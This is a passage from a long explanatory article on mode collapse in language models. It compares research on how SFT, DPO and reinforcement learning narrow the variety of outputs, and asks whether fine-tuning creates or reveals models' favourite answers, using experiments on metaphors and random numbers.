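OLMo 3 comes close to providing this. Karouzos and colleagues tested the thirteen checkpoints on prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written reasoning, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

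| Stage completed | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

The Think model lost 62 percent of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another 4 percent during direct preference optimization (DPO). The Instruct model lost 38 percent during SFT and 23 percent during DPO. The RL-Zero models, which skipped both stages, kept about 93 percent of the base model's variety.

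Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the model went through two rounds of SFT. Variety fell from 100 percent to 38 percent in the first round and rose to 62 percent in the second, a reversal that the Instruct column doesn't show. Both rounds used the same loss function, so the loss function can't be the whole explanation.

Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from which models wrote the example answers. Think's came from two related reasoning models, whereas Instruct's came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) offers some independent support, finding that fine-tuning on text from several different models better preserved the variety of a model's output. But the two OLMo 3 rounds also differ in other ways. The Instruct data has no written reasoning, it includes examples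 of using software tools, and the model trained on it was already giving less varied answers. A cleaner test would train the base model several times on the same requests and vary only the number of models that write the answers. Karouzos and colleagues worked with published checkpoints and leave such a test to future work.

DPO also affected the two lines differently, removing about 37 percent of the variety Instruct still had but only about 11 percent of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's answers were already so alike that the loss function registered little difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO had little effect. That explanation doesn't fit the data well, because Qwen models wrote both answers in the Think pairs, and how much those answers differ doesn't depend on how uniform Think's own have become. Differences in the preference data may matter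 more, since the Instruct set adds pairs judged by GPT models and multi-turn conversations.

Reinforcement learning had small effects on average, raising Think's variety by 4 points and lowering Instruct's by 5. But on grade-school mathematics, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37 percent of the base model's variety, presumably because the same standard method kept earning the reward. The kind of reward also mattered in the RL-Zero models. The one rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent.

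### Wrong answers and sameness among right ones

A base model's answers to a mathematics problem vary partly because many are wrong, and few users would mind losing the wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first across all the answers and then across only the correct ones. The second measurement shows whether training made the correct answers less varied or mainly removed mistakes.

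The share of the lost variety that was also missing among correct answers differed widely between tasks. It was about 83 percent for instructions about format, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for the programming problems in MBPP, and under 10 percent for those in HumanEval. The HumanEval figure depends on the measure, because a general text embedding may not capture differences in how two programs solve a problem. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs, Think's correct HumanEval solutions were fairly alike, with an average difference of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model scored 0.89, but on MBPP, so the comparison is rough.

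A related correction, counting only answers that meet a standard of quality, can reverse the ranking of models. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-tuned models used less varied wording but, with this correction, produced more varied content, largely because more of their answers met the standard. For example, if a base model gives sixteen different replies but only three are usable, it offers less usable variety than a tuned model that gives fifteen usable replies of four kinds.

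Removing wrong answers can't explain a loss of variety in stories, because stories have no wrong answers. By the Vendi score, 16 stories that the OLMo 3 base model wrote from one prompt were as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. The figure was about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. It compared two stories at a time, so its choices could not reflect how similar a model's stories were to one another. A preference dataset built from separate pairs doesn't capture this similarity either. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, so none of these models wrote better stories while keeping that variety.

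Unlike Instruct, Think reasons before it answers, but this explains little of why its answers are so similar. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell by as much as 32 percent, but the answers of all three Think checkpoints stayed about as similar as before, except in story-writing, where about 14 percent of the lost variety returned. The models had not been trained to answer without reasoning, but the result suggests that most of the loss of variety is in their parameters.

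The same experiment suggests that skipping SFT and DPO preserved variety among correct answers, and that the RL-Zero models didn't seem more varied merely because they made more mistakes. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49 percent right, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied.

### The case against DPO

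*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that SFT preserves variety and DPO destroys it. Mingyi Liu is an independent researcher who was not part of the team behind the opinion-poll experiments. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, whose developers published the checkpoint between SFT and DPO. Liu put 200 questions about common misconceptions to the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, drew ten answers to each question from each model, and grouped similar answers into clusters.

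Liu's figures are less one-sided than the conclusion. The last column shows how much of the total change from the base model to the final model had happened by the end of SFT.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Share of change at SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clusters per question, out of 10 | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 51% |
| Entropy of the clusters | 2.17 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 53% |
| Questions with a single cluster | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 38% |
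| Entropy of the next token | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 | 30% |

SFT and DPO reduced the number of clusters by almost the same amount. DPO looks worse only on the last two measures, and neither of those is a straightforward measure of variety.

The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one cluster. If the answers to a question go from nine clusters to two at SFT and from two to one at DPO, SFT did most of the narrowing, but the single-cluster rate changes only at DPO. The counts are also very small. Out of 200 questions, SFT added three single-cluster questions and DPO added five, which brought the rate to 1.5 percent and then 4 percent.

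Next-token entropy fell more than twice as far at DPO as at SFT, and Liu measured it on 200 questions with many tokens each, so that difference is solid. But Liu computed it along a single answer to each question, built by always taking the most probable token. It therefore shows how strongly the model favours one continuation at each step, and doesn't directly measure how much whole answers vary. A model can have several likely wordings and still always give the same content, or it can have several likely ways to begin, each leading to a different answer, with little uncertainty about the words that follow.

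Even the clusters mostly reflect wording. Liu merged two answers when they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, a method that takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. In a larger test on 790 questions, this method put all ten answers in one cluster for 40 percent of the questions, while an embedding model did so for 79 percent using the same answers. The method Liu used to compare stages therefore missed about half of the sameness in content. The wording of answers from OLMo 3's tuned checkpoints stayed varied while the content narrowed, and Liu's method would have largely missed a similar change during Zephyr's SFT.

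Liu repeated the experiment on Tulu 3 and counts the result as a second case of DPO reducing variety. But the mean number of clusters fell only at SFT, from 9.46 in the base model to 9.02, and rose to 9.31 in the final model. The single-cluster rate rose from 0 to 0.5 percent, a difference of one question. The last step also combined DPO with RLVR, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of DPO.

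Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO also removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining variety, and they cite work by Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) that found the steepest drop at DPO in story-writing. The explanation based on teachers does not easily account for Zephyr's results. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone generated the dialogues in Zephyr's SFT data, so variety should have fallen sharply at SFT, yet the mean number of clusters fell by only 7 percent. Perhaps Liu's measure missed most of the fall, or perhaps OLMo 3's much larger SFT set had a stronger effect. Running the embedding measure on the Zephyr checkpoints would help settle the question.

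The largest drop in variety in Liu's study was in Qwen3-14B, which went from 9.26 clusters in the base model to 3.58 in the chat model. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell which training stage caused the drop, because Alibaba has not released the checkpoints in between. Part of the drop also comes from the limit of 40 tokens per answer. When Liu allowed 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the chat model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30.

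### Why preference tuning favours the familiar

There are good theoretical reasons to expect preference tuning to make a model's answers less varied, whatever SFT has done before it. One is typicality bias in human raters. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Familiar phrasing is easy to read, and people may mistake that ease for quality.

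The formula for the ideal result of preference tuning shows what follows. Suppose an answer's reward is its real quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning. Substituting this into $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

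Among answers of equal quality, tuning raises the starting probabilities to a power. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the power is 3. Three sauces with starting shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent then have weights of 0.064, 0.027 and 0.027, or about 54, 23 and 23 percent of the total. If $\beta$ were 0.02, the power would be 11 and the most common sauce would take about 92 percent. A slight preference among raters for answers that sound normal is enough to cause this, even if no rater prefers that sauce.

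Raising probabilities to the power of 3 has the same effect on one-token answers as sampling at a temperature of one third. If this explanation is right, a temperature of 3 should therefore restore the original shares, and equally good answers should stay in the same order of probability. Janus found neither in text-davinci-002. A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and 1.9 produced nonsense before it produced variety. The model's favourite number was 97, while davinci's was 42. However, text-davinci-002 is a poor test of the theory, because its base was code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, and it had gone through SFT on highly rated answers instead of preference tuning. At most, these observations suggest that something besides typicality bias can make a model's answers less varied.

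Zhang and colleagues also proposed verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks the model for several possible answers, with a probability for each, instead of one. According to Liu's summary of their results, variety fell from 20.8 to 10.8 percent at the DPO stage, and the new prompt recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. If so, the tuned model still has much of that variety but doesn't show it in response to an ordinary request. Whether base models already contain the favourite answers is a separate dispute.

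Removing bias from the raters would not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common choices of reward and penalty have an ideal solution concentrated on few answers. This can happen whether the KL penalty averages over the new model's answers, as it usually does, or over the old model's. A popular explanation had attributed the concentration to the usual version, because it penalizes a model only slightly for dropping an answer that the old model sometimes gave.

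This can happen even when the reward is the same for all good answers. Suppose a model gives one good answer 10 percent of the time, another equally good answer 0.1 percent of the time, and bad answers otherwise. Bad answers earn 1 less reward than good ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal tuned model gives the common good answer about 99 percent of the time and the rare one about 1 percent. The ratio between them is still 100 to 1, as the formula requires, but the common one now makes up nearly all the output because the bad answers have almost disappeared. Making the two good answers equally frequent would require a higher reward for the rare one.

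Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning can by itself widen the gap in probability between equally good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the goal of maximising average reward. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model has one adjustable score for each answer. Each step changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so a common answer's score rises more than that of an equally good rare one. For example, two correct answers might have probabilities of 40 and 10 percent, with wrong answers making up the other 50. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a step of size 1 adds 0.2 to the common answer's score and 0.05 to the rare one's. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 4 to about 4.6. The proposed fix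 is to divide the reward by the answer's probability, which cancels the common answer's advantage.

OLMo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so this effect should apply to it. Instruct's large loss of variety on grade-school mathematics fits the argument, but Think's slight recovery does not. Reinforcement learning stops pushing the model once nearly every answer earns the full reward, and Think's answers to easy problems were already mostly correct and nearly identical before this stage. That may explain why Think didn't lose much more variety, but not why its variety rose.

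### SFT follows its data in both directions

SFT works differently, because it trains a model to imitate answers that themselves vary. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If people's answers split 40, 30 and 30 percent among three options, their collision probability is $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.3^2=0.34$. If a model's answers split 54, 23 and 23 percent, its collision probability is about 0.40. The collision ratio, which is the model's probability divided by people's, would then be about 1.17. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than the ones it imitates, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

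They proved a limit on how far the two can differ:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $C$ is the collision probability, $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's. SFT lowers the KL divergence on the right, so a model that fits its target closely enough must also match its variety. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

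Skobelev and colleagues trained four chat models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to pick one of the listed options as a member of that group. Before this training, three of the models gave far less varied answers than the people in those groups, with median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

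Training on a smaller dataset could make answers even less varied. Qwen3.5-2B began closest to the human level, but after training on a small number of examples its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22, and it fell only with more data. One reason is that a model fitted to few examples gives some answers too much probability by chance. Because collision probability squares each answer's share, uneven errors tend to raise it even if they average out to zero over many training runs.

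Not all chat models start out too uniform. When Skobelev and colleagues asked for computer programs, both Gemma models wrote solutions that were more alike than those of human programmers, but both Qwen models wrote solutions that were less alike. SFT on human programs moved all four models towards the human level, which made the two Qwen models less varied.

One-sided training data made models' answers less varied with all three training methods tested in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). The data consisted of two-option questions about everyday decisions, and the preferred answer was always on the same side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Three models were trained with SFT, one with DPO and another with RLHF. All of them chose the favoured side more and more often, including on topics left out of training. The SFT models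 chose it on nearly every test question after a small fraction of one pass through the data.

Ordinary SFT for chat falls between these experiments. The surveys supplied many people's answers to the same question, so the training data showed how much they disagreed. A chat dataset typically pairs each request with one example answer, and the model has to learn the range of acceptable answers from the examples for similar requests. When one or two teacher models wrote most of the answers, as they did for OLMo 3 Think, a model can match its training data closely and still give far less varied answers than people would.

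## Does fine-tuning create favourite answers or reveal them?

SFT may create a model's favourite answers, or it may only reveal favourites from pretraining. The difference matters to developers because more varied fine-tuning data should help if SFT creates the favourites, but may do little if it only reveals them.

The view that fine-tuning reveals favourite answers extends the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, with no preference data, and people judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. It isn't clear whether a favourite metaphor counts as part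 of a model's knowledge and abilities or as part of its format.

Researchers dispute the hypothesis even as a claim about abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that test scores kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law, and that suitable fine-tuning made models much better at using new knowledge.

### Alike from the first tuned checkpoint

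Fortier and colleagues argue that favourite answers come from pretraining too. They took 100 open-ended requests already known to draw similar answers and sampled 50 answers to each from the tuned checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
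| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers are already similar after SFT, and Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest, which fits OLMo 3 better than Tulu 3. In the smaller Tulu model, DPO cut the remaining distance between answers by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198. The table omits the base models, which need different prompts, so it can't show how much of the similarity arose during SFT.

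They also ranked the 100 requests by how similar the answers were, and compared the rankings from one stage to the next. The rank correlations, which would be 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.870 to 0.994. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore made answers more similar overall without much changing which requests drew the most uniform answers. Part of this stability probably comes from the requests, since some leave less room for variety whatever the model. A ranking from the base model would give better evidence of where the pattern began.

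### One metaphor among a thousand examples

To test whether fine-tuning creates favourite answers or reveals them, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on data they controlled. They started with 950 examples from LIMA, none of which asked for a metaphor, and added 30 requests for metaphors with answers of the form "X is a Y". These 30 did not cover the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or use the images they expected for those topics, such as a river for time. The examples therefore showed the model the form of a metaphor answer without giving it the expected answers.

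The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Its most common image was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. In a second version of the experiment, which used the format "Like Y, X is", the model had similar but weaker favourites.

The training data may still have had some influence. Fortier and colleagues describe it as free of related creative text, but LIMA includes 150 answers from a Reddit writing forum, among them love poems and short science fiction. Claude, itself a tuned model, wrote the 30 metaphors. Neither fact obviously explains why the model would choose a river.

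Next, the researchers kept the 30 format examples and added one metaphor for each topic. In separate training runs, this metaphor used the model's favourite image, its second favourite, its sixth favourite or an odd image involving food. After training on one example of the favourite, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of outputs, depending on the topic. The sixth favourite appeared in only 1 to 12 percent. Training on the food images, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake, did not make them common in the outputs.

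Those runs used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Fortier and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, training all the model's parameters. The table shows how often the model used its original favourite in each condition.

| Topic and favourite | Format examples only | With one example of the favourite | With one food metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
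| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Every favourite became less common with the food examples in the data, and the photograph fell by 47 points, even though none of the food images appeared in the outputs. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may account for some of the smaller drops. But if the pattern is real, an odd example can make a favourite less common without replacing it, which would be useful to a developer who wants more variety.

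The result for the sixth favourite also complicates the conclusion that SFT only amplifies what is already there. The sixth favourite metaphor for time was a thief, which is so common in English that the pretraining data surely contained it, yet fine-tuning on one example still had little effect. An answer can therefore fail this test even if it is present in the base model.

A simple calculation shows that the results don't require a boundary between amplifying an existing answer and introducing a new one. One example raised the river's frequency from 57 to 90 percent, which multiplies its odds by about 6.8. If each copy of an example did the same for any image, one copy would raise an image from 2 percent to 12 percent. It would raise an image from 1 in 100,000 to about 7 in 100,000, still too rare to expect in 100 samples. But five copies would raise that rare image to about 13 percent,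 six to 50 percent and seven to 87 percent.

Real training doesn't multiply odds by a fixed factor, and the starting probability here is invented, but the pattern resembles the one for the sandwich metaphor, which needed five to seven copies. SFT data can therefore introduce a favourite answer, although the effect of a single example depends heavily on how common its answer already was.

It is unclear how this applies to a full-sized dataset. Seven copies made up about 0.7 percent of the training set, and the same share of OLMo 3's SFT data would be roughly 16,000 examples. If the number of copies matters rather than the share, seven might be enough. The model also went through its small dataset 14 times before the checkpoint that Fortier and colleagues used, so it trained on the copied example 98 times.

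### Asking the base model directly

Fortier and colleagues also looked for favourites in three base models without any fine-tuning. The plainest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to finish. Llama 3.1's images then ranged from a rubber band to a worm. A second prompt first listed three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey. A third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt, to imitate the way an assistant begins a reply. This third prompt gave the most uniform answers in all three models, with these favourites:

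| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The contrast with the plain prompt may be smaller than it looks. Completions of the plain prompt often broke the "X is a Y" pattern, and the program that extracted the images sometimes missed them, which can make the answers seem more varied than they were. Even so, four words that mention neither time nor rivers led a base model to one answer 87 percent of the time. This is better evidence that fine-tuning reveals favourite answers than the fine-tuning experiments are, because it involved no further training.

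The context also affects which favourite appears. When the prompt listed common metaphors, Llama 3.1's base model described time as a river in 82 percent of answers and as a thief in 17 percent. When the prompt listed less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the river fell to 27 percent and 26 other images made up 71 percent. Examples about nature moved the answers towards seeds, mist and fog. The base model seems to have learned to follow clichés with more clichés, and an assistant's cheerful opening may have the same effect.

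One objection is that pretraining data may contain text written by chatbots, so a base model could learn the favourites of earlier tuned models. Ettinger and colleagues list reasoning text from QwQ, Gemini and Llama Nemotron models in the midtraining data of the OLMo 3 base model. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes instruction data as common in midtraining, and reports that a share of about 1 percent greatly reduces the SFT a model needs later. Fortier and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because it had seen more text of this kind. If so, the model would still have picked up its favourites during pretraining, but another model's fine-tuning might have created them.

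Some evidence points the other way. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers shifted the internal activity of two base models in the direction that marks the assistant character in their tuned versions. The base models then mostly wrote from the point of view of helpful kinds of people. The phrase "Happy to help" may likewise lead a base model to write as a helpful person rather than a chatbot. Repeating the metaphor prompts on a base model whose data predates chatbots would be a good way to test this.

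A second problem is that the favourites sometimes change. Of Llama 3.1's five favourites under the assistant prompt, only the river and the shadow remained favourites after the format-only LoRA training. The favourite metaphor for nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph, for language from a bridge to a map, and for hope from a light to a compass. The OLMo 3 7B base model called time a thief in 85 percent of its answers, but time is a river in all three samples that Fortier and colleagues print from its tuned checkpoints, one from each.

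They suggest that a base model has several possible favourites, and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. That is plausible, but it gives SFT a larger role than the word "reveal" implies. If a base model could favour either a thief or a river, the training that selects one of them partly causes the final taste.

### Does SFT select from what the base model can already do?

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) try to measure this kind of selection. They compare fine-tuning to crystal formation. The base model is like a liquid because small changes in a prompt lead to very different answers. During SFT, the answers settle around a "seed", a distribution of answers that the base model already gave to at least one prompt. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrate probability on the seed's most common answers.

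They tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, using 15 tasks such as choosing a random digit, rolling a die or naming a prime number below 50. They began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from formal phrases to a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers after each opening. Each checkpoint therefore had 100 distributions per task. The seed was the base model's distribution with the smallest average squared difference from the SFT checkpoint's distributions. To measure how far the answers had settled, they calculated

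$$r_d = \frac{\max_{x\in \text{SFT}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},x)}{\max_{x\in \text{base}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},x)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two distributions. The ratio is low when even the most distant SFT distribution is much closer to the seed than the most distant base distribution is.

The ratio was low after SFT in both models, meaning that openings that had drawn very different answers from the base model now drew nearly the same ones. During the later stages, the distributions moved slightly away from the seed's exact shape, while the answers that had made up the top 90 percent of the seed gained probability. Their combined probability ended at about 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. This is roughly what the formula for the ideal result of preference tuning predicts.

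The finding that the opening stops mattering after SFT is solid. The claim that SFT settled on a distribution the base model already had is weaker, because Samanta and colleagues looked at the SFT model's answers first and then took the best match among 100 candidates. With enough varied candidates, one will be close to almost any distribution.

If the base model's favourite digit after each opening were random, the chance that it matched the SFT model's favourite for at least one of the 100 openings would be $1-0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99 percent. For numbers from 1 to 500, the chance would be about 18 percent.

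The range from 1 to 500 was the notable exception, where the probability on the seed's main answers fell instead of rising. The search also failed to recover a seed for random colours and one-word metaphors for time. Samanta and colleagues attribute this to the size of these answer spaces, for which they would need better measures and a wider search for prompts. They may be right, and chance may not explain the good matches on the smaller tasks, since matching a whole distribution is harder than matching its favourite answer. A simple control would be to swap the digits in the SFT model's answers at random and measure how closely the best of the 100 base distributions matches the scrambled version.

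Samanta and colleagues also report that a seed from one model's base can predict how another model settles. But they found this "foreign seed" by searching the first model's distributions for the closest match to the second model's SFT answers, so the same problem arises. To make a real prediction, they would have to choose the seed before looking at the tuned model, which they list as future work. In the tests in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the midtraining mixes with the best overall results included instruction data, so the question about chatbot text applies here as well.

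Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more gradual change in OLMo 2. They told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They calculated the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. The average distance over five targets rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR.

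SFT caused 41 percent of that rise and DPO 44 percent, whereas Samanta and colleagues saw an abrupt change at SFT. Both findings can be true, because SFT may stop a model's answers from depending on the opening, while later stages continue to concentrate them on one option.

Two further experiments by Jang and colleagues link the effect specifically to instruction training. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens without instructions had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. They also scaled the change that SFT made to OLMo 2's parameters and added it to the base model. The distance was 0.317 with the full change and 0.410 with 125 percent of it. But the base models in all three families they compared were already poor at the two most complicated targets, so they conclude that tuning amplifies an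 existing weakness.

A model that always gives its favourite answer may still have information about the alternatives. GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls when the target was 70 percent A. It gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution, but the prompt had already stated them. On 100 questions from American opinion polls, it had to supply the percentages itself. On average, a single description differed from the real results by 0.22, while the combined answers of 100 simulated respondents differed by 0.46.

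### Random numbers before and after tuning

If tuning only revealed or sharpened what a base model does, the tuned model's preferences should be visible in the base model. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested this with requests for a random whole number, using 15 pairs of base and tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Instead of sampling answers, Ansari calculated the probability of each number $n$ directly:

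$$P(n)=\sum_{v}\Big[\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{prompt},v_{<i})\Big]\,P(\text{stop}\mid\text{prompt},v)$$

Here $v$ runs over two ways of writing the number, with and without a space in front, and $v_i$ are the tokens of $v$. The last factor is the probability that the model stops after the number. Without it, the probability of 1 could include replies that continue to 17.

Every tuned model spread its choices less evenly than its base model. Tuning also changed which kinds of number the models chose. In the range from 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of ten, excluding 100, 0.92 times the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely. For the typical tuned model, this figure rounded to 0.00. For other multiples of five, it fell from 1.10 to 0.16. The tuned models therefore strongly avoided round numbers, while the base models did not, at least with the prompt Ansari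 used.

Avoidance of the endpoints looks more like an existing tendency that fine-tuning amplified. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between, depending on the range, and tuned models almost never chose them.

The favourite number was hard to predict from the base model. In the range from 1 to 30, the favourite stayed the same in only 3 of the 15 pairs. Gemma 3 4B's base model gave 17 a probability of 3.1 percent, slightly below an even share, and the tuned model gave it 99.96 percent. In Qwen3 1.7B, 17 was the base model's favourite at 17.8 percent, but tuning reduced 17 to 0.04 percent and raised 15 to 99.3 percent. Sharpening alone can't change the favourite, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

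Results for smaller ranges fit much better with the idea that fine-tuning reveals existing favourites. When choosing a number from 1 to 10, 11 of 16 base models favoured 7, as did tuned models in 28 of 33 tests. When choosing from 1 to 5, most base and tuned models favoured 3. Perhaps pretraining text contains a clear convention for choosing a number up to 10 but not up to 30, in which case tuning would have more influence on the choice in the larger range.

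Ansari's tuned models had been through every training stage, so the experiment can't show whether SFT or later training created their avoidance of round numbers. Each base model also saw just one kind of prompt, with two solved examples whose answers were 4 and 9. With that prompt, OLMo 2's base model chose almost evenly among the numbers from 1 to 30, but it gave strongly uneven answers with the openings that Samanta and colleagues tried. If one of those openings made the base model avoid round numbers, Samanta and colleagues could say that fine-tuning had selected the avoidance, while Ansari would say that fine-tuning had installed it.

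The effect of model size is further evidence that fine-tuning does more than reveal existing favourites. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models give more varied answers, but that the loss of variety from instruction tuning gets worse with size. If tuned models inherited their sameness from base models, larger tuned models should be more varied. Someone who thinks fine-tuning only reveals favourites could reply that larger base models are more varied across contexts but also better at recognising which answer is conventional for an assistant.

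### What would count as latent?

The disagreement depends partly on what it means for a favourite to be latent in a base model. A probability above zero is not enough, because every possible answer has one. Finding a prompt that draws the answer out is not enough either, because almost any answer would then be latent. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for short strings to put before a text and found that four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

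One could instead ask how much information it takes to get the behaviour out of the base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do this for abilities. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

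Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program's length in bits includes any prompt, training examples or parameter changes it contains. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper limits on it.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring OLMo 3 32B's base model to 72.2 percent on grade-school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while tuned models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. These results suggest that pretraining makes good performance possible and later training shortens the program needed to reach it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled program length below which an ability should count as already present.

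The measure is also difficult to apply to tastes, because a prompt that simply names the sandwich is very short. Even an answer with a probability of one in a million takes only about 20 bits to specify. For a fair test, researchers would need a prompt that gives no hint of the answer. They would have to choose it before seeing the tuned model and use the same one across many topics.

With the opening "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama 3.1's base model came close to the tuned model's favourite metaphors. It already preferred the river for time, but for nostalgia it preferred a time machine to the tuned model's favourite, a photograph. None of the 30 metaphors in the fine-tuning data mentioned nostalgia or photographs, so the model most likely learned to associate the two in pretraining, even though the photograph became its favourite only after fine-tuning.

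## Where do the favourite words and brands that models share come from?

The base models of Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 all favour a shadow as a metaphor for doubt, although three different organisations trained them. Finished chat models share favourites too, often answering "serendipity" when asked for any word and Brooks when asked which running shoe they would pick. Models could agree because they learned from similar web text, because developers fine-tuned them on answers that other models wrote, or because similar judges ranked their answers during preference tuning.

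### How much do models from different makers agree?

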